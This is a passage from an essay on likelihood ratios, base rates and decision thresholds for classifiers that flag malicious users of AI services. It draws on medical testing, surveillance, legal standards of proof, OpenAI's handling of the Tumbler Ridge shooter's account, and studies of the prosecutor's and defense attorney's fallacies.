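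Adding weights requires an LR from each classifier. Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, objected to the line "Certainty: 60" in an intrusion detector's report. The number was the designer's estimate of how often an alarm meant a real attack, so it included a guess about the base rate. To combine two such numbers, we need to know the base rate behind each and remove one of them. Otherwise the base rate counts twice.

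### When classifiers make the same mistakes

Turing's sum is correct only if the clues are independent within each of two groups, the men who died of heart failure and the men who didn't. *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* (Good) gives the same two conditions for its theorem that weights add. For flags on rare harms, independence within the benign group matters most.

Suppose the second classifier still flags 90% of the malicious accounts, but also flags half of the benign accounts that the first one flagged. Of the 1,080 accounts with a first flag, 72 malicious and 500 benign accounts then have both flags. The second flag's LR is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and the probability of malice is only 13% rather than 89%. The second classifier's overall FPR can still be 0.9%, because these 500 accounts are a tiny fraction of the 90,000 benign accounts it flags. A test on ordinary benign accounts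 would therefore still give an LR of 100 and would not reveal that the two classifiers share so many false positives.

The remedy is to use the LR of the second flag given the first:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR of first flag × LR of second flag given the first.

Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, states that weights of evidence always add if each one takes account of the evidence before it. He points out that evidence used a second time then has a weight of zero. A second classifier that was a copy of the first would flag every account that the first one flagged, so its LR given the first flag would be 1.

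Medical testing provides data on combining results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes data from patients in Oxford who had symptoms and twice took a test for traces of blood in the stool, which can indicate bowel cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 9 of 10 | 129 of 1,299 |
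| Second positive, after a positive first | 8 of 9 | 63 of 129 |
| Second positive, after a negative first | 0 of 1 | 48 of 1,170 |

The first positive result has an LR of about 9, but the second has an LR of only 1.8 because false positives tend to recur in the same patients. Among cancer-free patients, 49% of those who tested positive the first time did so again, compared with 4% of those who first tested negative. The chance of cancer after two positives is therefore 11% (8 of 71 patients), rather than the 39% it would be if both results had the same LR as the first. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten cancers, but the false positives clearly recurred. Presumably many of the patients with repeated false positives were bleeding for some other reason, which a second test would detect again.

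Innocent look-alikes also make a second flag weaker evidence than it appears. In the earlier example with 2,000 professionals, the classifier flagged 80 malicious accounts, 600 professionals and 100 other people. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's within each of the three groups. The second classifier would flag 64 of the 80 malicious accounts, 180 of the 600 professionals and almost certainly none of the other 100. The probability of malice after both flags is therefore 64 in 244, or 26%. Multiplying the overall LR of 11,400 by itself would have given 99.9%.

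The flags in this example are dependent because "benign" covers different kinds of people, not because the classifiers share a flaw. Once a benign account has been flagged, it probably belongs to a professional. Good notes that weights of evidence can usually simply be added only when each hypothesis is a single, definite one, and "not malicious" rarely is. More classifiers of this kind wouldn't help much, because each further flag could multiply the odds that the person is malicious rather than a professional by only 2.7.

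### Measuring the dependence

To find the likelihood ratio of the second flag given the first, engineers need to know how often the second classifier flags benign accounts that the first has already flagged. Random samples contain few of these accounts. A test set of 20,000 benign accounts would include about two, and finding 185 such accounts would require a sample of nearly two million.

The service already has a better sample in the first classifier's false positives. In the audit from the previous section, reviewers investigated 200 flagged accounts and found 185 benign. If the second classifier flags 93 of the 185, its FPR given a first flag is about 50%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 57%. Even 20 accounts would be enough to tell 50% from 0.9%. If it flags none of the 185, the rule of three puts the rate below 1.6%, so the second flag's LR is at least 55, assuming a TPR of 90%.

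Reviewers have to judge all 185 without regard to the second classifier. If the service investigates only accounts with both flags, it learns how many of those are benign but not how many benign accounts did not get the second flag, so it can't calculate the rate. The result applies only to accounts with a first flag. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that studies in which only some people get the second test generally produce biased error rates unless the analysis accounts for how those people were selected.

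A correlation coefficient is a poor substitute for this rate. The share of benign accounts that get both flags is

FPR₁ × FPR₂ + covariance,

a formula that *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to tests for a disease of sheep. In the example with shared mistakes, the product is 9 in ten million and the covariance is 491 in ten million, so nearly all the double false positives come from the dependence. Yet the correlation between the two classifiers' flags on benign accounts is only 0.05. When flags are rare, a correlation that looks negligible can reduce an LR from 100 to 1.8.

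This limits what we can infer from a comparison of classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract dangerous information from a model. The scores of a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, correlated less with those of a separate classifier, which reads the text, than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers infer that the probe uses different signals, which is a good reason to pair different kinds of classifier. But every exchange was an attempted attack, so we can learn from the comparison about the attacks that both classifiers miss, but little about the harmless exchanges that both flag.

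Their live test is more informative about the second stage. Of the exchanges that the probe sent to the second stage, the system ultimately flagged about 0.9% (0.05% of traffic out of 5.5%). If nearly all the exchanges sent on were benign, the second stage's FPR given an alarm from the probe was at most about 0.9%. But the final score already includes the probe's score, so counting the probe's alarm as separate evidence would use it twice.

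### From messages to accounts

If a classifier wrongly flags one benign message in 100,000, and its errors are independent, the chance that a benign account with 2,000 messages gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2,000 ≈ 2%.

With a true positive rate of 80%, this classifier has a likelihood ratio of 80,000 for a single message. But if every account sent 2,000 messages, about 198,000 benign accounts would get at least one flag. Even if every malicious account were flagged too, the likelihood ratio for an account would be about 50, and only 0.05% of flagged accounts would be malicious. A benign account with 20,000 messages would have an 18% chance of being flagged, so a flag is weaker evidence against a heavy user.

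Errors on the same account are probably not independent, because people return to the same subjects. This makes the first flag stronger evidence and later ones weaker. The classifier produces about 200,000 false flags whether or not its errors are independent. If those flags fall on 10,000 benign accounts, twenty on each, only 0.1% of benign accounts have any flag, and the LR of having at least one can be as high as 1,000. But twenty flags on one account are then hardly stronger evidence than one. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* advises doctors to follow a positive result with a different test if they can, since the same test may repeat its mistake.

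The messages that weren't flagged are also evidence. Suppose a malicious user sends five harmful messages, and the classifier independently catches each with a probability of 80%. The chance that it catches exactly one is 0.6%. A benign account with 2,000 messages and independent errors has about a 2% chance of exactly one flag. A single flag is therefore evidence *against* this kind of malicious user, with an LR of about a third. It could still be evidence for another kind, such as someone who made one harmful request and then stopped. Engineers can avoid relying on such assumptions by measuring the error rates on whole accounts, separately for light and heavy users.

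### Counting many weak signs

Some systems count a person's suspicious attributes, such as places visited and payments made, and flag anyone with enough of them. Good describes a result of Turing's that when many small, independent clues are added together, the standard deviation of the total, in decibans, is about three times the square root of its average. If malicious people average +20 decibans, innocent people average about −20, with a standard deviation of about 13. Around one innocent person in fifteen will then have a total above zero, which means the evidence as a whole points toward malice.

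In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) calculates how false alerts grow in such systems. In the main example, a system tracks 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴. But the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average and has about a 0.023% chance of reaching 15, which means 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

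The tiny probability is misleading because it ignores the attributes that didn't match. Suppose targets are three times as likely as innocent people to match each attribute. Fifteen matches multiply the odds that someone is a target by 3^15, or about 14 million, but the 985 non-matches divide them by about 21,000. The LR for exactly 15 matches is therefore about 685. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that gives a 0.7% chance that the person is a target.

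Pollanen's main result estimates how many people a system can screen before a false alert becomes likely. If innocent people match λ attributes on average and the threshold is *c* times λ, that number is, up to a constant factor,

√λ × e^(λ(*c* ln *c* − *c* + 1)).

For the example, it gives about 1,500 people, while the exact chance implies one false alert per 4,400. The exponential makes the change from reliable to unreliable abrupt. The table applies the same model to a system that doubles its number of attributes.

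| Attributes | Threshold | False alerts per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 226 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 83,500 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 0.25 |

If the threshold stays fixed, doubling the data produces about 370 times as many false alerts. In Pollanen's border security example, an innocent person has a 1% chance of matching each of 100 attributes, and five matches trigger an alert. If the data grow by 50% a year, the average innocent person reaches five matches in about four years.

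Pollanen concludes that beyond a critical scale no change of threshold can prevent failure. The last two rows of the table don't support so strong a claim. Raising the threshold in proportion to the data makes false alerts much rarer, as the formula implies. But the system may then miss more targets, depending on how many of the new attributes they match, and Pollanen offers only a simple sketch of how missed targets would change. More data can improve a system if the new attributes are more common among targets than among other people and the operators keep adjusting the threshold.

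The warning is stronger when the attributes are correlated. For example, someone who passes one suspicious location will probably pass others nearby. Pollanen estimates, using a method Pollanen calls heuristic, that 10,000 squares on a city map might behave like only 64 independent ones, which would make high counts among innocent people much more common. Pollanen didn't test the predictions on data from working surveillance systems, which is rarely public.

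"At least one false alert" is also a harsh standard, since the account classifier produces a thousand false alerts and is still useful for choosing which accounts to investigate. Pollanen accepts that flags can keep some value when false alerts are common, and that they lose it only when false alerts vastly outnumber correct ones.

### Human review as another test

Many services have a person review flagged accounts. The reviewer's verdict is also evidence, with its own TPR and FPR. Suppose reviewers confirm the flags on 90% of the malicious accounts and 10% of the benign ones among the 1,080 flagged, which comes to 72 malicious accounts and 100 benign ones. A confirmation then has an LR of 9 and raises the probability of malice from 7.4% to 42%, so more than half of the people whose flags are confirmed are still innocent.

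The 10% must come from benign accounts that the classifier flagged, since those are the ones reviewers see. Reviewers who almost never mistake an ordinary account for a malicious one might still confirm many flags on security researchers, because what misled the classifier can also mislead them.

Reviewers usually also know about the flag. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person, and it shifted their own ratings. The effect didn't depend on whether the researchers attributed the decision to a computer or a human. In a follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, face masks made the task harder. Participants became less accurate and relied more on the algorithm's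 decision, but they were just as confident and seemed unaware of the change.

These volunteers compared faces, so the size of the effect may be quite different for moderators who read conversations. But intent is often hard to judge from text, and the follow-up suggests that reviewers rely on the algorithm most when their own evidence is poor. If knowing about the flag led reviewers to confirm 95% of the malicious accounts and 40% of the benign ones, their verdict would have an LR of 2.4, and only 16% of confirmed flags would be correct.

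One solution is to hide the flag and mix flagged accounts with unflagged ones, so that reviewers can't infer it. If reviewers need to see the flag, the service should measure their error rates with it visible, so that the LR already accounts for its influence. If a reviewer gives an overall probability of malice instead of a verdict, that probability may already include the flag, and multiplying its odds by 8,000 would then count the flag twice. Good makes the same point about jurors, who shouldn't treat the trial itself as evidence of guilt, because the reasons for it will come up again as evidence.

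Influenced reviewers can also distort the audits used to measure everything else. If the reviewers who confirm 40% of benign accounts as malicious checked the 200 flagged accounts in the audit, they would report about 88 malicious accounts instead of 15, and the service would conclude that 44% of its flags were correct. The service could detect this problem by returning flagged accounts that a thorough investigation had already cleared to the queue and counting how many the reviewers confirmed.

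## Deciding what to do about a flagged case

After one flag from the account classifier, the account holder has a 7.4% chance of being malicious. That justifies reading the account's recent messages, but not sending police to someone's home. How high the probability must be to justify an action depends on how much good the action does if the person is malicious and how much harm it does if they are innocent.

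### The break-even point

Let *G* be the benefit of acting on a malicious case, compared with doing nothing, and let *L* be the harm of acting on an innocent one. The classifier flags 80 malicious accounts and 1,000 benign ones, so a service that bans them all gains 80 × *G* and loses 1,000 × *L*. The bans are worthwhile only if *G* is more than 12.5 times *L*. For any flag, acting pays if

PPV × *G* > (1 − PPV) × *L*,

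and dividing both sides by (1 − PPV) × *G* gives

posterior odds > *L* / *G*.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the same rule for legal decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug or license a nuclear power plant. He then writes the posterior odds as prior odds times LR and moves the prior odds to the other side:

LR > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*L* / *G*).

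The threshold that a flag's LR has to exceed depends on the base rate, though the LR itself doesn't. If *G* is 12.5 times *L* and one account in 100,000 is malicious, the threshold is 99,999 / 12.5, or 8,000, which the account flag only just reaches. If one account in 1,000 is malicious, the threshold is 80. If a company found that a cutoff of 80 worked well at that rate and kept it where only one account in 100,000 was malicious, 99.9% of the flags it acted on could be wrong.

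Legal standards of proof fit the same formula. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff wins if the claim is more likely true than false (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard), which is the rule with *L* equal to *G*. Compared with that standard, the required LR is three times as high if "clear and convincing" evidence means a probability above 75%, and 19 times as high if proof beyond a reasonable doubt means 95%. On the large service, the three standards would require LRs of about 100,000, 300,000 and 1.9 million.

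Kaplow objects that such standards ignore consequences. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a fatal disease, and a treatment would save a sick patient's life but cause a healthy one only modest side effects. If the benefit is 100 times the harm, the LR threshold is 4 / 100, or 0.04, so the doctor should treat the patient even after an uninformative test with an LR of 1. Now suppose an activity is 80% likely to be harmful, but wrongly prohibiting it would do 100 times as much harm as rightly prohibiting it would do good. The LR threshold is then 25, so the regulator should still allow the activity after seeing evidence with an LR of 10, even though that evidence makes it about 98% likely to be harmful.

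### What the flag adds to expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a malicious account does $100,000 of damage, an account on the large service has an expected harm of $1 before the flag and $7,407 after it. The rise is the probability difference times the damage:

(PPV − *p*) × damage = 0.07406 × $100,000 = $7,406.

The likelihood ratio (LR) alone can't determine which flagged case to review first. A flag on the small forum, where one account in ten is malicious, has an LR of only 9, but it raises the probability of malice by 40 percentage points. If a malicious account does $100,000 of damage on either the forum or the large service, the forum's flag raises expected harm by $40,000, and a company that runs both and has one free reviewer should send that reviewer to the forum. If a malicious account on the large service did ten times as much damage,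 a flag there would raise expected harm by about $74,000, and the reviewer should go there instead.

The probability difference also gives the change in the value of acting. Before the flag, acting has an expected net benefit of *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. After the flag, the PPV replaces *p*. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(PPV − *p*) × (*G* + *L*).

But whether to act depends on the net benefit after the flag, not on how much the flag raised it. If *G* were 20 times *L*, acting against everyone on the forum would already have a positive net benefit at the base rate of one in ten, so a flag would not change the decision to act. The classifier would still be useful, because an unflagged account has only a 1.2% chance of being malicious, and the forum could leave those accounts alone.

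### From review to referral

Companies usually have several possible responses to a flagged case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its responses to users who may be planning violence. Trained staff review what the automated systems flag, and they can dismiss the case, escalate it for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

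The table applies the break-even rule to four responses on the large service, using invented ratios of benefit to harm.

| Action | *G* / *L* | Break-even PPV | LR needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Refusing to answer | 50 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Ban | 5 | 17% | 20,000 |
| Referral to police | 2 | 33% | 50,000 |

With an LR of 8,000, the account flag justifies a review and a refusal but not a ban. If a reviewer with an LR of 9 then confirms the flag, the combined LR is 72,000 and the probability of malice is 42%. Under these assumptions, that is enough for a ban or a referral.

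A review can be worthwhile even when acting on the flag alone would do more good than harm, because the rule only compares acting with doing nothing. Suppose the benefit of banning a malicious account were 20 times *L*, the harm of banning a benign one. Banning all 1,080 flagged accounts would then have a net benefit of 80 × 20 − 1,000 = 600 in units of *L*. Banning only the accounts that reviewers confirm, 72 malicious and 100 benign, would have a net benefit of 72 × 20 − 100 = 1,340. Reviewing first is therefore better as long as the burden of each review is less than about 0.7 units and the delay does little damage.

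Harsher actions don't always need stronger evidence, because the benefit can grow along with the harm. If the classifier looks for planned murders, the benefit of a referral might be 100 times its harm, which would make the break-even PPV about 1%. If the service had no way to review the 1,080 flagged people first, the rule would then tell it to report them all to the police, even though about 1,000 are innocent. Kaplow notices something similar in preliminary legal decisions, such as whether to open an investigation. In these decisions the critical LR can depend on the evidence itself, so an agency may be right to drop a case with strong evidence and pursue one with weaker evidence.

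*G* should include only the harm that an action would prevent. Banning someone who uses an AI model to write scam emails removes a tool they need, but banning someone who already has a gun and intends to shoot people may not prevent any harm. Bans and referrals also depend on different hypotheses, because a ban is for someone who has broken the service's rules and a referral is for someone who may be about to hurt people.

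### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police say about 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

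OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June. In a February 26 letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected her account and that human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but did not refer it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

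Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the shooter had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI's reasons for caution concerned *L*. In a statement in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said that it avoids over-enforcement because of privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

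OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer someone who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary writes that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account. This should catch more of the people who are planning violence, but it will also send the police to more people who aren't. In terms of the break-even rule, OpenAI either accepted a lower PPV or decided that those details were less informative than it had thought. Its letter contains no figures that would show which.

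OpenAI seems to be referring far more cases to law enforcement than it used to. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays the *Journal*'s reporting, puts the earlier figure at about 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, cites a company post that reports more than 200 for July to September. At that pace OpenAI would make over 800 a year, at least about 27 times as many as before, if the two counts cover the same kinds of case.

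*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. Survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing the company. On December 3 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may help a court decide whether the company was negligent, but they can't be used to estimate error rates for its flags because they come from only one user.

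### Counting the other cases

The PPV depends on how many accounts looked equally alarming to the reviewers, so the attack alone does not show that the flag was strong evidence or that OpenAI should have known it was. If ten accounts looked that alarming and one user went on to attack, the PPV was 10%. If 5,000 did, it was 0.02%, and referring them all would have sent the police to 4,999 people who were not going to attack anyone.

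Mint describes a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. The decision in his case looks correct and the one in Van Rootselaar's looks like a terrible mistake, but the reviewers had to make both without knowing what would happen.

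We can't estimate the LR from the attack either. It shows that the classifier can flag a future attacker, so the TPR is above zero, but we still don't know how many attackers it misses or how many harmless people it flags. Cases also become public because of how they ended. After a shooting, reporters and lawyers look for warnings in the attacker's chat history, but nobody does the same for users who never attacked anyone. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a similar case, in which a lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's tools flagged a man's account over mass-casualty weapons and that a human reviewer restored his access. Police later arrested him over bomb threats. If the allegations are true, the review failed in that case, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often reviews fail.

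Successful referrals are an equally selective sample. In Florida, a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* ("U.S. man who told ChatGPT of murder plan arrested after OpenAI report"). His lawyer said he didn't own the guns he had claimed to own. Rijo mentions a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody after a report from OpenAI and denies guilt. Even a conviction may not show that an attack would have followed, so the PPV for "committed a crime" could be much higher than the PPV for "would have killed someone".

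Rijo points out that OpenAI did not break down its 200 referrals, report their outcomes, or say how many users or conversations they came from. The count still limits the share of referrals that can have been correct, just as a flag rate does for flags. If 20 of that quarter's users would have attacked someone, at most 10% of the referrals can have been for those people.

Following everyone whom reviewers seriously considered referring, for a fixed period such as two years, would give a better estimate of the PPV. The most useful group is the people whom OpenAI banned but did not refer under the old criteria, because no police visit changed what they did next. If there were 300 of them and one carried out an attack, the PPV for an attack would be about 0.3%, with an upper 95% limit of 1.6%. For people whom the company did refer, the absence of an attack is ambiguous because the police may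 have prevented one. Investigators could look instead for signs of preparation, such as weapons or a written plan.

Estimating the LR requires a list of attackers compiled without looking at flags. If 30 people on the list had used the service and the classifier had flagged 12 of them beforehand, the TPR would be about 40%. If the classifier also flags one in 20,000 other users, the LR would be about 8,000. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo, its post doesn't list the measurements the report will include.

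Even with a reliable PPV, deciding whether a referral in June 2025 was worthwhile would require estimating its chance of preventing an attack. Castanet reports that the police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, so another visit might have changed nothing. If a referral has a one in ten chance of preventing an attack, *G* is a tenth of the harm of the attack, and the break-even odds are ten times higher than for a referral certain to prevent it. With eight lives at stake, *G* could still be very large.

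### Naked statistical evidence

The break-even rule can support acting against someone on statistics alone, which many lawyers and philosophers reject. Suppose 25 people carry televisions out of a store during looting, and the owner knows that 24 of them stole theirs. The other person paid cash but forgot the receipt, and nobody remembers their face. Each of the 25 is 96% likely to be a thief, yet most people think a court should not convict any of them on that basis. Roush's *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* uses this example to discuss *naked statistical evidence*, which consists only of how common something is in a group the person belongs to.

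The low chance of error makes the reluctance puzzling. People who refuse to convict on the 96% probability often accept an eyewitness, even when told that the testimony makes guilt only 95% probable. Roush surveys several explanations. Some philosophers think a verdict requires knowledge or full belief instead of a high probability. Judith Thomson wanted evidence with a suitable causal connection to the crime. David Enoch and his colleagues ask whether the court would still have believed the person was guilty if they had been innocent. Others, including David Papineau, think the reluctance is excessive or misplaced.

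Roush thinks probability can explain the problem if we consider how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, as well as the final probability. A court that convicted every customer with a 96% probability of guilt would convict all 24 thieves, but also the one innocent customer. Its true positive rate and false positive rate would both be 100%, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the 96% comes entirely from the base rate.

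Roush develops this with a factory example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. One widget in 1,000 is defective. Smith approves every widget without looking, while Jones uses a detector that is wrong 0.3% of the time. In a million widgets, Smith makes 1,000 mistakes, all of them defective widgets approved. Jones makes about 3,000 mistakes, but only about three are defective widgets approved, and the rest are good widgets rejected. Roush remarks that we can't choose between the methods without deciding how bad each kind of error is. If the widgets were masks for hospital workers, most people would prefer Jones's method.

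| | LR | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a television is a thief | 1 | 96% |
| A widget that Jones rejects is defective | 332 | 25% |
| A flagged account is malicious | 8,000 | 7.4% |

A flagged account is almost the reverse of the television case, because the evidence is strong but the probability of malice is low. When a harm is this rare, a service that waits for a high PPV before it acts can't be relying on the base rate alone. The objection to doing so is more serious where malice is common. If 96% of the accounts registered through a certain company belong to scammers, a service that bans them all treats the honest account holders like the customer who paid for the television.

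The LR doesn't fully separate the two kinds of evidence, though, because it depends on the population. Suppose the looted store is in a town with 24 thieves and 10,000 other people. Every thief carried out a television, and so did one of the others. Carrying one out has an LR of 10,000, which is higher than the account flag's, and the probability of guilt is still 96%. The LR is 1 only if we start with the 25 people who carried out televisions. Likewise, the account flag has an LR of 1 among the 1,080 flagged accounts, because all of them were flagged.

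Kaplow's analysis of deterrence suggests another reason to care about the LR. He argues that when a penalty is meant to influence behavior, the best threshold depends on how many harmful acts it deters and how many harmless ones it discourages, and the base rate may not matter. Roush describes a prison yard in which 24 of 25 hooded prisoners attack a guard and no one can tell which prisoner stayed out of it. If a court convicted all 25, a prisoner would have nothing to gain by staying out. A service that bans people for asking about computer security creates a similar problem, because innocent professionals may stop asking, including many whom the classifier would never have flagged.

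Both arguments favor looking for evidence that distinguishes flagged people from one another before taking serious action against any of them. A message in which the account holder names a victim would be such evidence.

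## Reporting the strength of a flag so that it is not misread

Whoever decides what to do about a flagged account often knows the classifier only from someone else's report. If that report gives a single number, the reader can easily make one of two opposite mistakes.

Thompson and Schumann (1987) named both fallacies in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. They had met an experienced prosecutor who calculated the probability of guilt by subtracting the frequency of a matching trait from one. If the defendant shared the criminal's blood type and 10% of people had that type, he concluded that the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann called this the *prosecutor's fallacy*. By the same reasoning, if every lawyer and 10% of all people own a briefcase, anyone with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer.

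An account holder flagged by the account classifier is 7.4% likely to be malicious. A reader who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would put the figure at 99.99%, because the classifier flags 0.01% of benign accounts. A reader who mistook the LR of 8,000 for odds of 8,000 to 1 would also get about 99.99%. Despite the fallacy's name, defense lawyers have used it too, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025).

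The *defense attorney's fallacy* is to treat a match as irrelevant because many other people would also match. If 1% of people have the blood type, the lawyer argues that the match means nothing because about 10,000 people in a city of a million share it, even though hardly any of them are suspects. The same fallacy applied to flags is to say that a flag shows nothing because 93% of flagged accounts are benign. Davis and Follette came close to this when they called evidence of infidelity nearly worthless. The 93% is correct when nothing else is known about the account, but the flag has still made malice thousands of times more probable. If other evidence had already put the chance of malice at 10%, the same flag would raise it to 99.9%.

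For an account picked out of ten million, the prosecutor's fallacy overstates the probability of malicious intent by more than 92 percentage points. The error is much smaller for a suspect with a 10% chance of guilt beforehand, for whom the fallacy gives 99.99% and the right answer is 99.9%. Thompson and Schumann expected the fallacy to matter little when the matching trait is rarer than 1%, because both answers would be close to certainty, but the right answer can be far lower when guilt is very unlikely beforehand.

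### Two experiments with students

In Thompson and Schumann's first experiment, 144 students read about a man arrested near a liquor store after a robber in a ski mask had held it up. Their first estimates of the probability that he was guilty averaged 25%. Then they read that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of this if he were innocent, and the rest read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million. They all then estimated the probability again.

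| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 16 of 72 (22%) | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Defense attorney's fallacy | 6 of 72 (8%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Average final estimate | 72% | 53% |

The researchers counted a final answer of exactly 98% as the prosecutor's fallacy (13.2% of students overall) and an unchanged estimate as the defense attorney's fallacy (12.5%). These counts are rough, because a student who began at 50% and applied Bayes' theorem correctly would also have ended at 98%, and one who left the estimate alone may have distrusted hair comparison. The drop in the prosecutor's fallacy from 22% to 4% is still large, but the rise in the defense attorney's fallacy could be due to chance.

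In the second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thinks a murder victim's neighbor is 10% likely to be the killer, then learns that the neighbor has the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. The students read an argument for each fallacy, and after each one said what the detective should now believe. The correct answer is 92%.

29% of the students accepted the argument for the prosecutor's fallacy, but 68% accepted the one for the defense attorney's. In their own estimates, 4% committed the prosecutor's fallacy at least once and 66% the defense attorney's. The average estimate was 28%. Even students who had so far read only the prosecution's argument left the estimate at 10% about half the time, perhaps because they noticed a flaw in the argument and then disregarded the blood test as well.

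Most students in both experiments therefore gave the evidence too little weight. Thompson and Schumann still considered the prosecutor's fallacy the main danger of admitting such evidence, because a jury that ignores a statistic is no worse off than if it had never heard it. But a service that ignores its flags is worse off, because it has to find the malicious accounts some other way.

### Words, ratios and counts

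Researchers have since tested several ways to present evidence. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers and concluded that those papers don't show which format is best.

The *effective likelihood ratio* (effective LR) measures how much weight a person gives to evidence. It is their odds after hearing the evidence divided by their odds before. In the reviewed studies, it was almost always far too low, whatever the format. When an expert reported an LR of one million, the median effective LR was often below ten. If account reviewers gave a flag as little weight, they would think a flagged account had at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious.

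People usually gave more weight to larger LRs, but the increase may happen in a single step. In one experiment, average judgments were about the same for LRs of 5 and 55. They were higher for LRs of 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but differed little among those three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may treat all LRs above some threshold between 100 and 450 alike. If so, many readers wouldn't distinguish a flag with an LR of 800 from one with an LR of 800,000.

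Some forensic scientists replace the number with words. On one scale in the review, an LR between 2 and 10 is "weak support", one between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong support", and one above a million is "extremely strong support". The account flag would then be strong support for malice, which is correct but leaves out the base rate. Words can also mislead people when the LR is low. In a study by Martire and colleagues, 64% of people told that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a hypothesis treated it as evidence against that hypothesis. The error rate fell to 32% when people saw the whole scale, and was 13% when they saw a numerical LR.

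It is less clear which format prevents the prosecutor's fallacy. Three of the reviewed studies compared LRs with *random-match probabilities*, the chance that a random person would match: Nance and Morris, Thompson and Newman, and Bali and colleagues. The last two also tested descriptions in words.

| Study | What it counted | LR | Match probability | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris | Own estimate fits the fallacy | 8% | 2% | |
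| Thompson and Newman | Accepted a fallacious statement | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali and colleagues | Accepted a fallacious statement | 93% | 74% | 84% |

People rarely commit the fallacy when they give their own estimates, but they very often accept it when they judge someone else's statement. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants accepted statements that merely sounded like the testimony, which would explain the high rates. But readers of reports about flags also see fallacious summaries written by others, and may accept them just as easily.

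Slides published by NIST, the American standards institute, show how mock jurors voted, grouped by the errors they accepted. Some jurors accepted the chance of a random match as the chance that somebody else was the source of the evidence. Of those who accepted only this error, 32% voted to convict, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defense attorney's fallacy. More than a quarter of all the jurors accepted both errors, and 5% of these voted to convict. The errors may not have caused the verdicts, since jurors who already favored acquittal may have found the defense argument more convincing.

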